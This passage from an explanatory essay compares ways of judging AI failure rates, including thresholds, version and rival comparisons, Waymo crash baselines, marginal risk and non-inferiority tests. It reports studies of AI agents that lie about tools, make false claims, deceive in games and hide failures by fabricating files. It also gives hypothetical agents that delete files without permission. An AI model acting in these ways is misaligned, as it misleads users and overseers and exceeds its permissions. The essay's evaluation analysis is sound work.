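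A developer could also disclose its threshold to a regulator without making it public. Under the EU Code, developers submit their safety frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes a duty to publish summaries of them. If a developer gave the AI Office its exact threshold before testing, officials could see whether it had changed by the time of release, but the public would have to rely on them to report the change.

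## Should a rate be judged against other models, people or earlier versions instead?

A rate can be compared with that of an earlier version, rival models or people who do the same work, or with what would happen without the system. If OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor, the company needed only the comparison with the earlier version, not a fixed limit.

### The case for comparing

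A rate is often hard to interpret on its own. Suppose an assistant leaves out something important in 5 per cent of its summaries of medical letters. A clinic manager can't tell whether that is good until she knows whether her staff do the same in 1 per cent of their summaries or 15 per cent. To set a fixed limit instead, she would have to estimate how much harm a missing detail does, which she may be unable to do.

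Many decisions are also choices between available options. If the clinic can choose between an assistant that omits something in 5 per cent of summaries and one that does so in 8 per cent, a limit of 2 per cent excludes both, but somebody still has to summarise the letters.

Comparisons can also be more accurate than the rates they are based on, because some errors affect both sides equally. With s and f again standing for the shares of true failures and of harmless answers that a grader flags, a model with true failure rate r has a flagged rate of sr + f(1 − r). For two models with rates r₁ and r₂,

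difference in flagged rates = (s − f) × (r₁ − r₂).

Suppose two models have true failure rates of 3 and 2 per cent, and the grader flags 80 per cent of failures and 1 per cent of non-failures. The flagged rates are then 3.37 and 2.58 per cent. The models are in the right order, and the difference between them is 0.79 percentage points, close to the true difference of 1. But the second model would fail a limit of 2.5 per cent that its true rate meets. Using the same prompts for both models also makes the comparison more reliable, because an unusually hard set of prompts tends to raise both rates.

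Comparing two models offers less protection against grader errors when failures are rare. If the models' true failure rates are 2 and 1 per 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags another 100 per 100,000 for each, the flagged rates are about 102 and 101. The difference is still about 1 per 100,000, but it is easily lost in random variation, and one model no longer looks twice as bad as the other. The errors also don't cancel if the grader makes them at different rates for the two models.

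### The previous version

Comparing a model with its predecessor shows whether an update made its behaviour worse. Developers can usually test both versions under the same conditions, and they can often undo the update. The comparison can also reveal a problem that nobody has set a limit for. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools more than three times as often as GPT-5.2, which would be a reason to investigate even without a limit on such lies.

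Small increases in the failure rate can add up when each release is compared only with the one before. If each release is allowed a failure rate 10 per cent higher than the last, the rate can grow to 2.6 times its original level over ten releases without any of them failing the comparison. A developer can prevent this by also comparing every release with one fixed older version.

The comparison can also make the new model look worse than it is if people give it harder work. Suppose the old model did only short tasks and failed at 1 per cent of them. The new one fails at 0.5 per cent of short tasks and 4 per cent of long ones, and half its tasks are long. Its overall failure rate is 2.25 per cent, more than twice the old model's, although it fails half as often on short tasks. The developer should compare the two on short tasks and judge the long ones separately.

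### Rival models

Comparing a model with its rivals helps a buyer, provided researchers measured all the models the same way. *Trilemma* (2026) tested how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. Four of 20 agents running Claude Opus 5 made explicit false claims, as did 2 of 20 running GPT-5.6 Sol and 41 of 140 running models with publicly available weights. With only 20 agents per model, the gap between Claude and GPT could easily be due to chance.

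The researchers also counted agents that misdirected someone without making a specific false claim. For the open models, this label included a check based on the agent's written reasoning. They couldn't read the reasoning of Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they skipped the check for those two and warned that the counts were not directly comparable. If a buyer ranked the models by misdirection, the order would partly depend on whether the researchers could read each model's reasoning.

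The developer's name can also be a poor guide for buyers choosing a model. *Four Bridges* (2026) measured deception in a game in which one agent knows that a room is deadly and the others don't. The informed agent behaved deceptively in 59 to 100 per cent of runs with Claude models and 6 to 90 per cent with GPT models, depending on the model.

A lower rate of deception didn't necessarily protect anyone, either. At least one uninformed agent entered the deadly room in 94 per cent of runs. The figure was similar whether the informed agent was deceptive or honest, unless it disclosed the danger. Some honest agents steered the others elsewhere without explaining why. Anyone who cares about the outcome should compare how often agents enter the room as well as how often models deceive.

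Even if every model on sale is bad, buyers can only choose among them, but a regulator can require all the developers to improve.

### People doing the same task

Human performance seems a natural standard for work that people already do. Driverless cars are the best-developed example, because police have recorded human crashes for decades and researchers can estimate how far people drive.

Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, carried out the newest peer-reviewed comparison. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, compared 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 with human driving in 2023. They matched the human benchmark to Waymo's driving in several ways:

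- They used the counties where Waymo drives, around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.
- They calculated the human rates for surface streets.
- They combined crash records with traffic data to get separate human rates for different times of day and days of the week.
- They compared crashes with the same outcomes, such as an injury or an airbag deployment.

Where and when the driving happens matters because human crash rates vary widely with both. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that on surface streets, drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates in Waymo's cities are 2 to 6 times the average, depending on the day and the type of crash. The share of driving done overnight is about four times as large for Waymo's taxis as for people.

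Human drivers with the same mix of places and times as Waymo's cars would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the crash rate of human drivers overall. Compared with this matched benchmark, Waymo's rate was 82 per cent lower for crashes with any injury, 86 per cent lower for those with an airbag deployment and 90 per cent lower for those with a serious or fatal injury. If the matched benchmark were 1.5 times the overall human rate, a rate 82 per cent below the benchmark would be only 73 per cent below the overall rate.

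Scanlon and colleagues didn't divide the crashes by type. An earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), had sorted crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven groups. Its largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The 2026 paper compares only the mix of crash types, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. It can't show whether they crash less often than people, because a fleet with twice the human rate of every type of crash would still have the same mix.

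Waymo has an interest in these results, so independent checks are valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, had to account for a difference in reporting. More than half of crashes in the United States in 2019 were never reported to the police, whereas companies had to report even very minor contact with a driverless car. The researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 incidents, asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, and judged that 22 per cent were at least possibly reportable.

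Counting only these, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. The study didn't match the time of day, and it relied on Waymo's own mileage figures. The advantage varied by city, from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than people, but the sample was small.

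Waymo's cars have still had too few fatal crashes for a direct comparison with human drivers. The company's latest figures cover over 220 million miles, but RAND calculated that the comparison would take 275 million even if nobody had died. The evidence that these cars prevent injuries is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they prevent deaths.

### Which people, and which alternative?

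The average crash rate for human drivers counts crashes by drunk and exhausted ones. Of the 359 injury crashes that Waymo estimates its cars avoided, 189 would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when impaired driving is most common. The average is the right benchmark for a city that wants fewer injuries, because impaired drivers are on its roads. A sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a driverless taxi home should expect a smaller benefit than the average suggests.

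People also disagree about whether "better than humans" is enough. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of state road safety offices complains that we have expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting a human driving record" with many thousands of deaths. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) replies, in effect, that human drivers are a terrible standard. It also lists harms that a crash rate leaves out, such as blocking emergency vehicles, and cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers.

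Both sides have a point, because they are considering different decisions. For someone who is going to travel by car anyway, the relevant comparison is with human drivers. A city deciding whether to spend money on buses should compare driverless taxis with buses too. If a driverless taxi reduced its passengers' risk of death by 80 per cent compared with driving, someone who switched to it from the bus would still double their risk.

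### Is there a human rate for deception?

Human rates are much harder to find for comparison when an assistant deceives its user or sabotages its work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that hide their failures with employees who lie to their bosses to make a good impression. In tests of 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools, the agents typically guessed results, substituted other sources or fabricated files without reporting that they had done so. The comparison with employees is only an analogy, because the reported results do not include a rate at which people hide a broken tool from a manager.

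*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing a measured human baseline. In the study, people delegated a task to human or machine agents and could ask the agent to cheat. They did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but machines were far more likely than humans to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions specific to the task reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

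This is good evidence that an employer can't assume a machine will refuse a dishonest request as often as a person would. However, it measures obedience to someone who wants to cheat, which is a different failure from lying to the user. An agent could always obey dishonest instructions and still rarely lie to its own user.

Researchers could measure how often people lie to users by giving participants the same tasks, tools and opportunities to hide a failure as the AI system. The incentives would be hard to match, since people may fear losing their jobs. The experiment would also be expensive for rare failures. If each task took half an hour, ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 tasks without a lie, or 15,000 hours of work. Company records can't replace the experiment because they include only the lies and sabotage that somebody noticed.

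Even a perfect human baseline would not show how failures cluster. Suppose 2,000 employees do 5,000 tasks each a year and lie in 1 of every 10,000. Replacing them with an assistant that lies equally often leaves the expected total at 1,000 lies a year. But the employees' lies will mostly have separate causes, while copies of one assistant can fail together. Hundreds of the assistant's lies could therefore come in one week.

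### The world without the system

A system's *marginal risk* is the risk it adds to what would exist anyway:

marginal risk = probability of harm with the system − probability of harm without it.

Releasing a model that gives criminals instructions they could find in a library may add little risk. This added risk, called marginal risk, is the most direct measure of what a release changes, and it counts benefits too. Waymo's taxis, for example, cause some crashes but replace human driving that would have caused more.

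A system's marginal risk is hard to estimate because nobody observes the world without it, and the estimate depends on what we assume that world would contain. Suppose the yearly probability of an attack is 1 in 10,000 without AI, and any one of five equally capable models would raise it to 5 in 10,000. Once the first model is available, the other four add almost nothing, so each of their developers can truthfully say its model's marginal risk is close to zero. Once all five are available, the first developer can say the same, because withdrawing its model would change nothing, even though the five models together have made the attack five times as likely.

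Some developers' safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and, Semafor reported, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

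If companies judge their models against each other's, their standards may fall together. If one company weakens its safeguards, a second may do the same because the first has, and a third can then cite both to justify weakening its own. Each decision may be reasonable on its own, but the public ends up with less protection than any of the companies originally promised.

Developers can reply that acting alone may achieve little or even make things worse. If a careful company holds back a model and its customers move to a careless rival, the total risk may rise. OpenAI's framework also sets conditions meant to prevent a race to the bottom. Before adjusting its requirements, the company must confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than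 the other developer's.

These conditions help, but the last one still lets OpenAI lower its standard whenever a rival does. If the rival blocks 90 per cent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 99 per cent to 91. If the rival later blocks only 80 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 81. The condition about overall risk could prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. The reply about careless rivals also depends on how many customers would switch and whether the rivals would have slowed down too. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable consideration for one release, but somebody also has to limit the total risk from all the models, and a single company can't do that.

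### Ratios and differences

Any comparison can use a ratio or a difference, and the two can rank changes differently. Suppose one failure rises from 1 to 10 in a billion messages and another rises from 10 to 11 per cent of messages. The first becomes ten times as common and the second 1.1 times as common. But in a service with 1 billion messages a day, the first change adds 9 failures a day and the second adds 10 million. The first change matters more only if each of its failures does over a million times as much harm.

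Multiplying the difference between two rates by the harm per event gives the damage a change does. A large ratio between the rates is more useful as a warning that something about the model or its users has changed. It may also be an early sign of a trend, and two more tenfold rises would take the rate of the first failure to 1 in a million.

Waymo reports 0.02 crashes with serious injuries per million miles in San Francisco, against a human benchmark of 0.39, and 0.01 in Phoenix, against 0.10. At these rates, moving 100 million miles of driving from people to Waymo would prevent about 37 such crashes in San Francisco but only 9 in Phoenix, even though the percentage reductions are similar, at about 95 and 90 per cent. The percentages are also sensitive to rounding. A rate published as 0.01 could be between 0.005 and 0.015, so the reduction in Phoenix could be between about 85 and 95 per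 cent.

It is therefore best to publish both rates, from which readers can calculate the ratio and the difference themselves.

### Testing that a new version is no worse

A developer who compares two versions may report "no significant difference" between their failure rates. That can mean that the versions are equally safe, or that the test was too small to detect a difference. A *non-inferiority test* avoids this problem by requiring evidence that the new version isn't much worse than the old one. Medical researchers use these tests to compare new treatments with existing ones.

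The developer first chooses a margin δ, the largest increase that would be acceptable. After testing both versions on n tasks each, the developer calculates an upper limit for the true increase:

upper limit = (p₂ − p₁) + 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n],

where p₁ and p₂ are the observed failure rates of the old and new versions. The new version passes only if the upper limit is below δ.

For example, suppose the old version fails in 1.0 per cent of tasks and the new one in 1.1 per cent, with a margin of 0.5 percentage points. With 10,000 tasks each, the upper limit on the increase is about 0.38 points, so the new version passes. With 1,000 tasks each, the upper limit is 0.99 points, so it does not pass. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case, so a developer who relied on it could pass more easily by collecting less data.

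The test requires many more tasks when failures are rare. Suppose both versions fail once in a million tasks, and the developer wants to show that the rate hasn't risen by more than 1 in a million. The developer would need about 16 million tasks from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. Collecting that many may be possible with messages from actual use, but seldom with agent tasks before a release.

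Choosing the margin also requires a judgement about harm, so the test doesn't avoid the difficulties of setting a fixed limit. If the developer compares each release only with the one before it, the margins can add up. Four releases that each use the full margin of 0.5 percentage points would raise a failure rate from 1 to 3 per cent.

### When the two standards disagree

A failure rate can be lower than the rate it is compared with and still exceed a fixed limit, or be higher and stay within the limit. For example, the rate might be how often a hypothetical booking assistant tells customers it has made a reservation when it hasn't, or how often a hypothetical coding agent deletes files without permission.

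| | Previous rate | New rate | Fixed threshold | Comparison | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking assistant | 2 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent | Pass | Fail |
| Coding agent | 1 per million | 10 per million | 50 per million | Fail | Pass |

Over a million tasks, the old booking assistant gives 20,000 customers a false confirmation and the new one gives 10,000, but the threshold allows only 1,000. If the company is going to keep the service running, it should switch to the new version immediately, because the old one would mislead another 10,000 people. But the improvement is not a reason to keep the service running. The company could send bookings to its staff, or have another program check every reservation, until the rate falls below 0.1 per cent.

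The new version of the coding agent deletes files 10 times in a million tasks, up from once in the earlier version. If these counts came from testing each version on a million tasks, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance only about 1 per cent of the time, so the increase is probably real. The 95 per cent interval for the new rate is about 5 to 18 per million, well below the developer's limit of 50, so the agent is acceptable by that standard. But the developer should find out what changed before the next release, because another tenfold rise would take the rate to 100 per million, twice the limit.

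A developer could combine the two standards in several ways:

| Rule | Booking assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a version that passes both | Reject | Reject |
| Accept a version that passes either | Accept | Accept |
| Use the threshold to decide whether to run the service, and the comparison to choose the version | Replace the old version, but restrict the service until it meets the threshold | Keep the old version unless the new one's benefits justify the extra deletions |

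Requiring both could leave the worse version of the booking assistant in use, even though it sounds the safest option. Accepting either is too permissive, since a developer with a terrible product could keep releasing versions that are each only slightly better. The last rule gives the most sensible results here because it applies each standard to the question it suits. It also fits the principle that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

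The threshold should take priority over comparisons when a single failure would be catastrophic or irreversible, and when people can do without the system. In such cases, improving on a bad predecessor or rival doesn't justify the risk. The threshold should also take priority when the harm falls on people who didn't choose the system and get little benefit from it.

The comparison should matter more than the limit when the job has to be done and every option exceeds the limit. If an ambulance service's dispatchers send 3 per cent of crews to the wrong address, and the limit is 1 per cent, a system that does so 2 per cent of the time is an improvement. The comparison should also count for more when failures are minor and easy to correct, or when the grader is too unreliable to show whether any system meets the limit.

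A new version can also be better in one respect and worse in another. Ziosi and colleagues describe a risk management principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk can be acceptable if it comes with an equal or greater reduction in risk elsewhere. If the coding agent's new version deletes 9 more files per million tasks but exposes 200 fewer passwords, it may be safer overall. Comparing the two requires a common measure of harm, and Ziosi and colleagues note that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. A developer can reduce this difficulty by allowing trade-offs only between risks that are each below their own threshold. Exposing 200 fewer passwords could then justify 9 more deletions per million tasks, but not 90, because that would put the agent over its limit of 50.
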